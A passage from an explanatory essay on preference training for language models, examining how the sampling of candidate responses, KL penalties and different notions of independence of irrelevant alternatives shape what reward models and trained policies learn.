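Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the missing variety matters for training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, and prepared three sets of candidate responses: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated samples from the same model, and the original PRISM responses from 21 models. An AI judge, standing in for a population of raters who all hold a given value, picked the response in each set that best expressed that value.

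The team then tried to teach that value to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: putting ten examples of chosen responses in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen responses, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). The same judge compared each resulting model's responses with those of the original model, so a win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates among the six runs that changed the models' weights (three methods, two models).

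| Value to learn | Ordinary draws, one model | Ordinary draws, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |

Counting the runs that only used examples in the prompt, negatively correlated sampling beat both kinds of ordinary sampling in 31 of 32 comparisons. In the exception, the smaller model did worse at survival values with negatively correlated examples (43%) than with examples from 21 models (49%). Pooling 21 models with ordinary sampling produced a modest shift toward survival values, but a single model with a different prompt did better than the whole pool.

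The secular-rational row is a check on the formula 2p(1 − p). Models already express these values by default, so p is close to one and the formula gives a value close to zero. As predicted, models learned almost nothing about these values from the ordinary data. A model that starts near the target also has less room to improve, which may be why the gains in that row are the smallest.

This experiment uses no human preferences. The judge labels the data, grades the results and, in the GRPO runs, supplies the reward. Zhang and colleagues defend the design by saying they wanted to know how candidate sets affect what a method can learn, whoever the rater is. The design works well for that purpose, even though the judge agreed with human labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. It doesn't show how much a model would learn from human raters judging the same candidates.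 They also acknowledge that their method's success on two value dimensions is weaker evidence for it than the usual method's failure on two is against the usual method.

Differences in KL penalty complicate the comparison between GRPO runs, but they can't account for most of the effect. The team set the penalty separately for each run to keep models from collapsing into refusals. Runs on ordinary draws often needed a higher penalty, which would hold those models closer to where they began. But when the smaller model learned traditional values, the penalty was the same for ordinary and negatively correlated samples from one model, and the win rates were still 51% and 83%, respectively. Nearly all the DPO runs used one setting, and they had similar gaps.

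### How alike are the responses of different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of responses without reference to values. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then compared every pair of responses using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content. On a scale where 1 means identical, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

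Jiang and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 2 with min-p, which excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two responses to the same prompt are when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs such as one response that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same register. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which is a considerable difference.

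Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, while many other images, such as a glacier or a candle, were rarer. In data from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had studied, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses. If a developer drew four responses at random from this second dataset, all four would mention a river about two-thirds of the time.

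Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the models do produce rare metaphors, so changing the prompt can bring out rarer ideas. But many of these rare metaphors came from five models that often replied with a list of several. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 never appeared in a response that offered just one. A rater comparing single metaphors would therefore have seen far fewer of the 37.

Neither team had a human baseline, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity, so it remains open whether models are narrower than people on these prompts. That comparison matters less for the agenda, because raters can't choose a glacier metaphor that no sampled response contains, however common or rare it would be among human writers. The pattern also seems to extend beyond English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found the effect generally across them.

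Most of the narrowing happens before preference training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed four open models through their training and found that responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. That comparison again relies on embeddings, so they also counted metaphors. They gave untuned base models the opening of a metaphor about time, preceded by a cheerful phrase typical of an assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, and two other base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Without the assistant's phrase, Llama's completions varied much more.

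Fortier and colleagues then tried to change which metaphors the model favored by adding one metaphor per topic to a small fine-tuning set. When the added metaphor was already the most common, it rose to between 48 and 92% of responses. When it was deliberately odd, such as comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. The model adopted a food metaphor for time only after the set included five to seven copies of the same example. The experiment used about a thousand training examples and one base model, so the results may not apply to commercial systems. They do suggest that a few human-written examples won't easily get a model to produce a rare response. A model's responses can lack variety before anyone rates them, and later rounds of training may reduce that variety further.

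### The score of a response nobody compared

Real reward models score a response by its features. If they instead stored a separate number for each response, the score of a response that was never compared would be arbitrary, because its number would not appear in the loss. A simplified feature-based model can show where the score of such a response comes from.

Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, r(y) = w·φ(y), where φ(y) lists the features of response y and w their weights. For one comparison, let d = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) be the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. The loss for that comparison is −log σ(β·w·d), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

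−β·(1 − σ(β·w·d))·d

The gradient is a multiple of d, the difference between the two responses' features. If one of the features is "mentions faith" and either none or all of the responses in the data mention faith, that entry of d is zero in every comparison, and training never changes the feature's weight. If the weight started at −0.5, then with β = 1 the fitted model would predict that a response mentioning faith beats an otherwise identical one only 38% of the time, whatever raters think.

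Features overlap in a neural network, so comparisons of other responses will shift the score somewhat. But the score also depends on its starting point, which comes from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Across 27 versions of that question, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The pattern reversed when the researchers used 27 other prompts to ask for the worst thing ever. Earlier work had found that two reward models from one developer, trained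 on the same preference data but built on different base models, differed in their top-ranked word, with one putting "Freedom" first and the other "Love".

Christian and colleagues repeated this in a controlled experiment, training reward models from both bases on the same data with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between a third base model, Qwen, and the other two. One-word answers are a special case, and few raters can have compared many of them, so the test shows how a reward model behaves where it has little preference data.

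Training can push a policy toward responses it previously produced rarely or never. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's responses.

### How the KL penalty holds rare responses down

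Even a good score may not make a rare response common, because training targets a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), where π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy. If raters like two responses equally and the reward model scores them equally, a response that was 99 times rarer than the other remains 99 times rarer.

To become more common, a response needs a higher reward than its rivals. Suppose a kind of response has probability p under the reference policy and all other responses share one reward. Its odds start at p/(1 − p), and a reward advantage of Δ multiplies them by exp(Δ/λ). Reaching even odds requires

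Δ = λ·log((1 − p)/p)

For p equal to one in a million, this advantage is about 13.8λ. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the advantage into the share of head-to-head comparisons that the response would have to win. The table gives this share for β = 1 and three strengths of the penalty.

| Starting probability | Advantage needed | Win rate needed, λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
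| 10% | 2.2λ | 90% | 61% | 53% |
| 1% | 4.6λ | 99% | 71% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 6.9λ | 99.9% | 80% | 59% |
| One in a million | 13.8λ | 99.9999% | 94% | 67% |

If the penalty for departing from the original model is strong, a rare response has to be almost unanimously preferred before the trained model gives it half the time, whereas a clear majority is enough if the penalty is weak. But a weak penalty also magnifies errors in the reward, which is least reliable for rare responses. A strong penalty protects against these errors by blocking rare responses in general, including good ones.

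*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every option some probability, the optimal policy under the penalty does too. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can raise that probability. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling does.

Researchers differ in emphasis on how reinforcement learning with a KL penalty affects the diversity of a model's outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining during training without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards, the target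 distribution itself tends to concentrate on few outputs. The two claims are compatible. Staying close to the reference policy preserves diversity if the reference policy has any, and the metaphor counts suggest that for some prompts it has little.

The formula describes the ideal endpoint, which reinforcement learning has to reach by sampling. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy generates along the way, so a response with a probability of one in a million may never be sampled and rewarded. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes this as limited exploration within the range of the reference policy.

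Rarity thus works against a response in two ways when the same model is both the sampler and the reference policy. Raters seldom compare the response, so its score is unreliable, and it needs a larger advantage to become common. Drawing candidates from other models, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3, can fix the first problem but not the second.

### Can reward models fill the gap?

One objection is that this matters little, because the purpose of a reward model is to score responses that no one has compared, and a good one can do so correctly. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that the language model it is built from already has an understanding of text. Such a model doesn't need a comparison for every glacier metaphor to recognize a fluent one. If raters prefer tactful replies to one kind of bad news, the reward model can probably apply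 that preference to another kind. *GRAM* (2025) tries to strengthen this ability by first training a reward model to generate pairs of responses without preference labels, so that it learns about the range of possible responses before it is trained on any preferences.

Researchers commonly measure a reward model's generalization by the share of unseen comparisons it ranks correctly, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). If those comparisons come from the same sampler as the training data, they leave out the same responses. A reward model could rank nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong about every reply that mentions faith.

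Tests with more varied responses give less encouraging results. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four responses in distinct styles for each prompt and checked whether reward models ranked the one that fit a particular user's preference first. The best of 24 reward models did so 49% of the time. Jiang and colleagues, who had 25 people judge each example, found that reward models match human ratings less well on responses that people disagree about, even when the responses are of similar overall quality. Neither test isolates responses that nobody compared, but both suggest that reward models are weakest on matters of taste and values, where general signs of good writing are little help.

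The GRPO runs in the Community Alignment study suggest that the rarity of some responses would limit learning even with a perfect reward model. The judge supplied the reward directly, so it could score a traditional response properly however rarely one appeared. The smaller model still learned almost nothing from ordinary samples, reaching a win rate of 51%, compared with 83% from negatively correlated samples under the same KL penalty. In GRPO, the policy writes four responses to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, so there is nothing to reinforce if all four are equally secular. In the successful run, fine-tuning on the more varied samples had already taught the model to write traditional responses before reinforcement learning began.

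The argument that a reward model can generalize to responses it hasn't seen is most convincing for qualities that nearly all raters value and that vary in every candidate set, such as clarity or relevance. The reward model has seen many contrasts in these qualities, and a new response only combines familiar features in a new way. When a preference divides people and the candidates never bring it out, the votes contain no information about which side is larger, so the reward model's score must be based on something other than the raters' views.

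## Three meanings of independence of irrelevant alternatives

If raters never see a response, its score is guesswork, but if they do see it, it can affect how two other responses rank against each other, as C did in the earlier Borda count, where B could beat A only with C on the ballot. Several different conditions that rule out such effects are all called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so one can read both that RLHF satisfies IIA and that it violates IIA. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) explains that both statements can be true because different fields use the term for different properties.

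The confusion goes back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem made the term famous. He illustrated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies, but that is an example of something else. In the table, a menu is the set of options available for one choice, and x and y are any two options.

| Condition | What stays the same | What varies | What must not change |
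|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's condition | The menu, and how each person ranks x against y | People's opinions of the other options | The group's ranking of x and y |
| Contraction consistency | Opinions | The menu, which shrinks but keeps the chosen option | The choice |
| Luce's condition | Opinions | The menu, which always contains x and y | The ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y |

### Arrow's condition

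Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. The Borda count violates it. In the earlier example, B won with a score of 1.25 to A's 1.20.

Now suppose that the 35% of raters who ranked the responses B, C, A come to like C less and rank them B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and 65% of raters still prefer A to B. But A's score rises to 1.55 while B's stays at 1.25, so A wins even though the menu is the same.

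### Contraction consistency

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property α, requires that the option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) describes a common idea of rational choice, in which a community ranks all conceivable options once and then takes the highest-ranked one available. Such choices satisfy contraction consistency because an option that ranks first among ten also ranks first among any five of them that include it.

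A group's choices can violate contraction consistency even if each member has a fixed ranking, as they did under the Borda count with A, B and C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether RLHF also violates it. Two-fifths of their simulated raters preferred red to green and green to blue, and the rest preferred blue to red and red to green.

The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the data covered only red and blue, the model nearly always answered blue after RLHF. When the data also included green, it nearly always answered red. The researchers formally define IIA as Arrow's condition, but this experiment changes the set of options, so it tests contraction consistency instead.

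A single person can violate contraction consistency too. Suppose a rater picks a short answer that leaves something out over a long, thorough one. Then we add a third answer that is the same length as the thorough one but slightly less thorough. Nobody should prefer this third answer to the thorough one, but its presence can make the thorough one look better and lead the rater to switch to it.

Researchers call this the decoy effect or attraction effect. *DeepHalo* (2026) models menu-dependent choice by including in each option's value a term for every other option present. A decoy's term raises the value of the option that dominates it. In the related compromise effect, a middle option becomes the most popular when it is between two extremes, as a medium-length answer might between a very short and a very long one. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026)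 proposes a model that can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, so the two may need different explanations.

### Luce's condition

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's condition is about probabilities. Give every option i a positive strength v_i, and suppose that the probability of choosing it from a menu is its share of the menu's total strength:

P(i | menu) = v_i / (sum of the strengths of all options on the menu)

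Then the ratio of two options' probabilities is v_i/v_j, regardless of which other options are available. Adding an option lowers the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion.

In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's condition requires the ratio of drivers to red-bus riders to stay at one to one. If the two buses are equally popular, each option must then get a third of the commuters, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third. More plausibly, half still drive and a quarter take each bus, which makes the ratio two to one and violates Luce's condition.

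Every commuter in this story has consistent preferences. Some prefer to drive, and the others want a bus of any color. Luce's condition can therefore fail for a population even when every person in it has a stable ranking.

### Where the conditions enter preference training

The Bradley-Terry model is Luce's rule applied to menus of two, with v = exp(β·r). If ratios are the same in every menu, the pairwise odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The three groups of raters whose choices no set of rewards could reproduce violate this equality.

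| Step | Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One rater chooses from a candidate set | Contraction consistency | Yes, if the rater has a stable ranking; decoys can break it |
| A reward model fits many raters' choices | Luce's condition | The fit assumes it, but the raters often break it |
| Raters' opinions determine the fitted scores | Arrow's condition | No, because opinions of a third response can reverse two others |
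| Developers remove a response from the data and refit | Contraction consistency | Not always, as the color experiment shows |
| Someone picks the highest-scoring response, with scores fixed | Contraction consistency | Yes |
| The KL-penalized policy generates a response, with rewards fixed | Luce's condition | Yes, for the ideal policy |

The last entry follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives

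π*(y)/π*(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))·exp((r(y) − r(y′))/λ)

No third response appears on the right-hand side, so a finished reward model can look immune to irrelevant alternatives. It works like Arrow's community, which ranks everything once and then consults the list. The other responses influenced the model's ranking earlier, during training.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves out

Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the theorem's requirements for them. The procedure must accept every possible combination of individual rankings and always return a ranking, which may have ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. No individual may be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail. The procedure must also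 satisfy Arrow's condition. With three or more options, no procedure meets all these requirements.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition but can produce a cycle, while the Borda count avoids cycles but violates that condition. A reward model's scores can't form a cycle either. So if the model accepts any combination of opinions and no single rater dictates the scores, it must sometimes violate unanimity or Arrow's condition.

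Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to raters who rank a model's outputs. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model while respecting democratic norms, even if the raters represent the users perfectly. Two developers whose raters hold the same opinions could produce different models by combining those opinions differently. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish their voting rules, for example in model cards. Mishra also recommends aligning models with specific groups of users, based on a theorem of Sen's about individual rights that needs no independence condition.

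The recommendation to publish voting rules is sensible, but Arrow's theorem is hardly necessary to justify it. Majority voting and the Borda count disagree over A and B, which already shows that the choice of rule matters. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule violates at least one of his conditions, but that doesn't make all rules equally bad. The theorem also applies only to procedures that take rankings as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the impossibility can be avoided if raters give grades instead.

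The theorem also doesn't show that sampling matters. Arrow takes the options and the people as given, and assumes that everyone's full ranking is available. The theorem would also apply to raters who had ranked every response a model could write, in which case there would be nothing left to sample.

Satisfying Arrow's condition would not guarantee protection from changes in the menu, either. A committee could let voter 1 decide whenever there are three options and voter 2 decide whenever there are two. The rule for each menu size has a dictator, so it satisfies Arrow's condition. But if voter 1 ranks the options X, Y, Z and voter 2 ranks them Y, X, Z, removing the losing option Z changes the winner from X to Y. Showing that sampling matters requires holding a particular procedure and opinions fixed while changing which options people compare or how often.

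### Choosing one response from several

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) do this in *RLHF and IIA* for raters who pick a favorite from a candidate set. In their deliberately simple model, there are two kinds of response, and each rater wants one kind and is indifferent between responses of that kind. For example, 60% of raters might want a detailed answer and 40% a brief one. If a set contains several answers of the kind a rater wants, the rater picks one of them at random.

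Suppose that every set contains two detailed answers, D1 and D2, and one brief answer, E. The 60% who want detail split their votes, so D1 and D2 get 30% each and E gets 40%. For sets of any size, the usual loss fits Luce's rule,

P(y | set) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(y′)) over the responses y′ in the set)

with β = 1. To match the observed shares, the reward model has to give E a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, above the other two. If raters had compared only D1 with E, D1 would have won 60% of the time and its reward would have been 0.41 above E's. Adding D2 reverses the ranking, although no rater thinks any less of D1.

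Like the commuters with two buses, these raters have stable preferences but together violate Luce's condition, which the reward model assumes. The model cannot represent D1 and D2 as competing for the same voters, so it treats each one's 30% as a sign of low quality.

In Xu and colleagues' general setup, the language model being trained draws every response in a set independently. Let ζ be the probability that it writes the kind the majority wants, and let k be the size of the set. Among sets that contain both kinds, the average share of responses of the majority's kind is

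F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k)

A reward model that scored both kinds equally would expect raters to choose the majority's kind in a fraction F of these sets. If they choose it less often, the fit concludes that it is the worse kind. The majority therefore has to be larger than F to get the higher reward:

| How often the model writes the majority's kind | Sets of 2 | Sets of 3 | Sets of 4 | Sets of 8 |
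|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 82% |

The more often the model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be. Pairs avoid this problem because a pair that contains both kinds always contains one of each.

Xu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 60% of raters wanted one kind of response, and the model initially wrote that kind 80% of the time. After training on pairs of responses, the model wrote that kind consistently, but after training on larger sets, it consistently wrote the kind that only 40% wanted. DPO failed in the same way because it relies on the same assumption about choices.

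The complete takeover depends partly on their training objective, which multiplies the reward by the number of comparisons, so the KL penalty matters less as data accumulate. With a fixed penalty, the damage has a limit. A reward advantage of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a brief answer by about 4 when λ = 0.2 and by about 300 when λ = 0.05.

They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 added more information. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to favor an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. Each set of answers had one from each model in the first dataset, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both datasets.

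The reward model trained on pairs ranked the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test comparisons. The one trained on sets of four did so less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This fits the theory, because three of the four answers came from GPT-4, so equal scores for both sources would imply that GPT-4 wins 75% of the time. The margin was narrow, though, and an 80% majority should have prevented the reversal. The experiment shows that a working reward model can fail this way, but with one prompt and artificial raters it can't show how common the failure is.

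### Which formats avoid the reversal

Asking raters to compare two responses at a time avoids the reversal for reward models and for DPO. Xu and colleagues also suggest converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise results, though they warn that this may have other flaws. Whether this works depends on what raters report. Suppose they report only their pick, and it is counted as a win over every other response in the set. E then beats D1 in the 40% of cases where raters pick E, and D1 beats E in the 30% where they pick D1. The fit gives E the same 0.29 advantage as before.

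Full rankings solve this problem because raters who put D2 first also report that they prefer D1 to E, so D1 wins 60% of its comparisons with E. The InstructGPT format therefore avoids the reversal, even though its raters saw up to nine responses together.

Some training methods fail even when raters compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning is meant to make a model's outputs reflect the range of people's preferences, and it uses the log-probability of a response as its reward. If 60% of raters prefer any detailed answer to any brief one, it trains the model to make each detailed answer 1.5 times as probable as each brief one. With 10 possible answers of each kind, detailed answers get 60% of the total probability, as intended. If there are 100 possible brief answers instead of 10, detailed answers get only 13%.

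Xu and colleagues expect the bias in practice to run the other way, toward long responses, because a long message usually has more equivalent wordings than a short one. They prove a similar failure for another method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). DPO does not have this problem because its reward is relative to the reference policy. When an idea has many wordings, the trained policy and the reference policy both spread its probability thinly across them, so the number of wordings cancels out.

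### Does a third response change the choice between two others?

Xu and colleagues' raters never change their preference between two responses when a third appears. Real raters might, as the decoy effect suggests, and then the order of two responses, even in a full ranking, would depend on what else was in the set. Recent direct tests have mostly used AI judges, and it remains unclear how strongly the effect influences people who compare chatbot responses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for instance, studies the attraction and compromise effects in people and in language models that imitate them, but with product choices.

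Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to preference training in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response came last in the list, the order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. They report no reversal rate for repeated rankings of an unchanged set, so some of these reversals may be noise.

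An earlier study, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), removed one option from a list of four. Removing the correct answer significantly changed how models ranked the rest, and removing a wrong one had a smaller but noticeable effect.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They made nearly 300,000 calls, running every option set twice to separate the effect of adding options from noise. The tasks, such as identifying what a bank customer wants, had correct answers, so they did not measure taste. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival. After correction for noise, typical shifts in log-odds ranged from 0.20 to 0.52, enough to turn a 50% chance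 into 55% to 63%.

An added option that resembled the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, so the shifts did not look like a decoy effect, which would have made the wrong answer more attractive. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct answer's average probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's condition predicted a fall to about 49%. Jev's choices were thus much closer to the commuters' than to those Luce's rule predicts.

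A second model in the study, Kev-4B, scored each option separately, as a reward model does. Other options barely affected the odds between any two, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct answer's probability almost as much as Luce's condition predicts. Scoring responses one at a time keeps other options from changing the ratio between two scores, but it also prevents the scorer from accounting for duplicates. The mismatch that Xu and colleagues describe can arise without human raters if an AI judge that behaves like Jev picks its preferred responses from large sets and a reward model then fits those picks with Luce's rule.

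### What pairwise display prevents

When only two responses are shown, a third cannot act as a decoy or take votes from a similar response. But raters still judge each response in the context of the other. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses an AI judge preferred, then rewrote the rejected one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. Across four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When the judges scored each response separately, it flipped in 9%.

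Comparing responses in pairs also encourages judges to find differences that don't matter. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, judges who compared them declared a tie at most 7% of the time, whereas separate scores were identical in 85 to 93% of cases. These judges were also AI models, and the size of the gap may differ for people. Separate scoring can miss subtle differences, though, and raters may use the scale differently.

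Human choices between two responses may not be very stable either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences. Reward models learned from the resulting label errors, but the standard measures of their performance did not visibly change.

Finally, even when people see only two responses at a time, a third response elsewhere in the dataset can change the fitted ranking of A and B, depending on how often the sampler produces it.

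## How the frequency of one response changes the ranking of others

A reward model learns each response's score from comparisons with many opponents, and the sampling distribution μ determines how often each opponent comes up. A response that does well against common opponents can therefore get a higher score than a response that beats it head to head.

### Average win rate against the sampler

Pick a response x, draw an opponent from μ, and ask a random rater to choose between them. The chance that the rater prefers x is

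s(x) = Σ μ(y)·P(x ≻ y)

The sum runs over every response y that μ can produce, including x itself, with P(x ≻ x) set to one half. I call s the sampling-weighted Borda score; *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) defines the same quantity and calls it the normalized Borda count. If μ gives every response the same probability, s ranks responses as the ordinary Borda count does. Otherwise, comparisons with the responses that μ produces more often count for more, just as a tennis player's win percentage depends mostly on the opponents they play most often.

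### What the best fit reproduces

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, draw both responses in each pair independently from μ, and let the reward model give each response any score at all. The expected loss is then

L(r) = − Σ μ(x)·μ(y)·P(x ≻ y)·log σ(β·(r(x) − r(y)))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of a winner x and a loser y. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one response's reward leaves the loss unchanged.

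Consider a small increase in r(z), and write σ_zy for the fitted chance that z beats y. The increase lowers the loss in comparisons that z wins, at a rate proportional to 1 − σ_zy, and raises it in comparisons that z loses, at a rate proportional to σ_zy. Against opponent y, z wins with probability P(z ≻ y), so the net effect is proportional to

−P(z ≻ y)·(1 − σ_zy) + (1 − P(z ≻ y))·σ_zy = σ_zy − P(z ≻ y)

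This is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Adding up the opponents in proportion to their frequency gives the derivative:

∂L/∂r(z) = β·μ(z)·Σ μ(y)·(σ_zy − P(z ≻ y))

For any response with μ(z) above zero, the derivative is zero only if

Σ μ(y)·σ_zy = Σ μ(y)·P(z ≻ y) = s(z)

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves in Proposition 2 that, for every response the sampler can produce, the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces that response's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampler's distribution μ. The fit can still overestimate a response's chances against one opponent and underestimate them against another, provided the errors cancel when weighted by how often the sampler produces each opponent.

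### From win rates to a ranking

Matching the averages also fixes the order of the rewards. Let G(t) be the average win rate that the fitted model would predict for a response with reward t:

G(t) = Σ μ(y)·σ(β·(t − r(y)))

Every response faces the same distribution of opponents, so the same function G applies to all of them. Since G increases with t and G(r(z)) = s(z), the fitted rewards r rank responses exactly as s does.

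*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for pairs chosen uniformly at random, where s is the ordinary Borda count. The paper studies hidden context, its term for anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. It credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also cites work from 2009. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to unequal sampling and to DPO. The reward implied by a DPO policy, which depends on the ratio of π to π_ref, also ranks responses in the order of s, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the effect.

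Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their version in a small synthetic experiment. Options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. At 0.8 and above, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Average value was about the same on both sides of the cutoff, but the Borda count fell from about 0.9 to 0.45 because half the people ranked options above the cutoff near the bottom. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average value.

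### The same raters under two samplers

In the running example, 65% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. To make it concrete, A could be a blunt answer, B a diplomatic one and C an evasive one. The scores of A and B are

s(A) = 0.50·μ(A) + 0.65·μ(B) + 0.55·μ(C)

s(B) = 0.35·μ(A) + 0.50·μ(B) + 0.90·μ(C)

Subtracting gives 0.15·(μ(A) + μ(B)) − 0.35·μ(C). The three probabilities add up to one, so

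s(A) − s(B) = 0.15 − 0.5·μ(C)

A gets a higher reward than B when C makes up less than 30% of the samples, and a lower one when C makes up more. The relative frequency of A and B doesn't matter. The ordinary Borda count gives each response a third of the weight. This puts C just over the threshold, so B narrowly won that count earlier.

The table compares a model that rarely evades with one that usually does. The rewards use β = 1, with C's reward set to zero. The last row gives the ideal trained policy for λ = 0.2 when the sampler is also the reference policy.

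| | Model seldom evades | Model usually evades |
|---|---|---|
| μ(A), μ(B), μ(C) | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| s(A) | 0.573 | 0.555 |
| s(B) | 0.473 | 0.805 |
| s(C) | 0.298 | 0.455 |
| Fitted rewards of A and B | 1.19 and 0.77 | 0.42 and 1.70 |
| Most common response after training | A, 89% | B, 99.7% |

Raters have the same preferences in both columns, and C has the lowest score in both. But how often the model produces C determines which of the other two ranks first, because it changes how often each is compared with C rather than with the other. When the model usually evades, most comparisons between different responses are between an answer and an evasion. Ninety percent of raters prefer the diplomatic answer to an evasion, but only 55% prefer the blunt answer to an evasion. Direct comparisons of A with B fall from 69% of the comparisons between different responses in the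 first column to 6% in the second.

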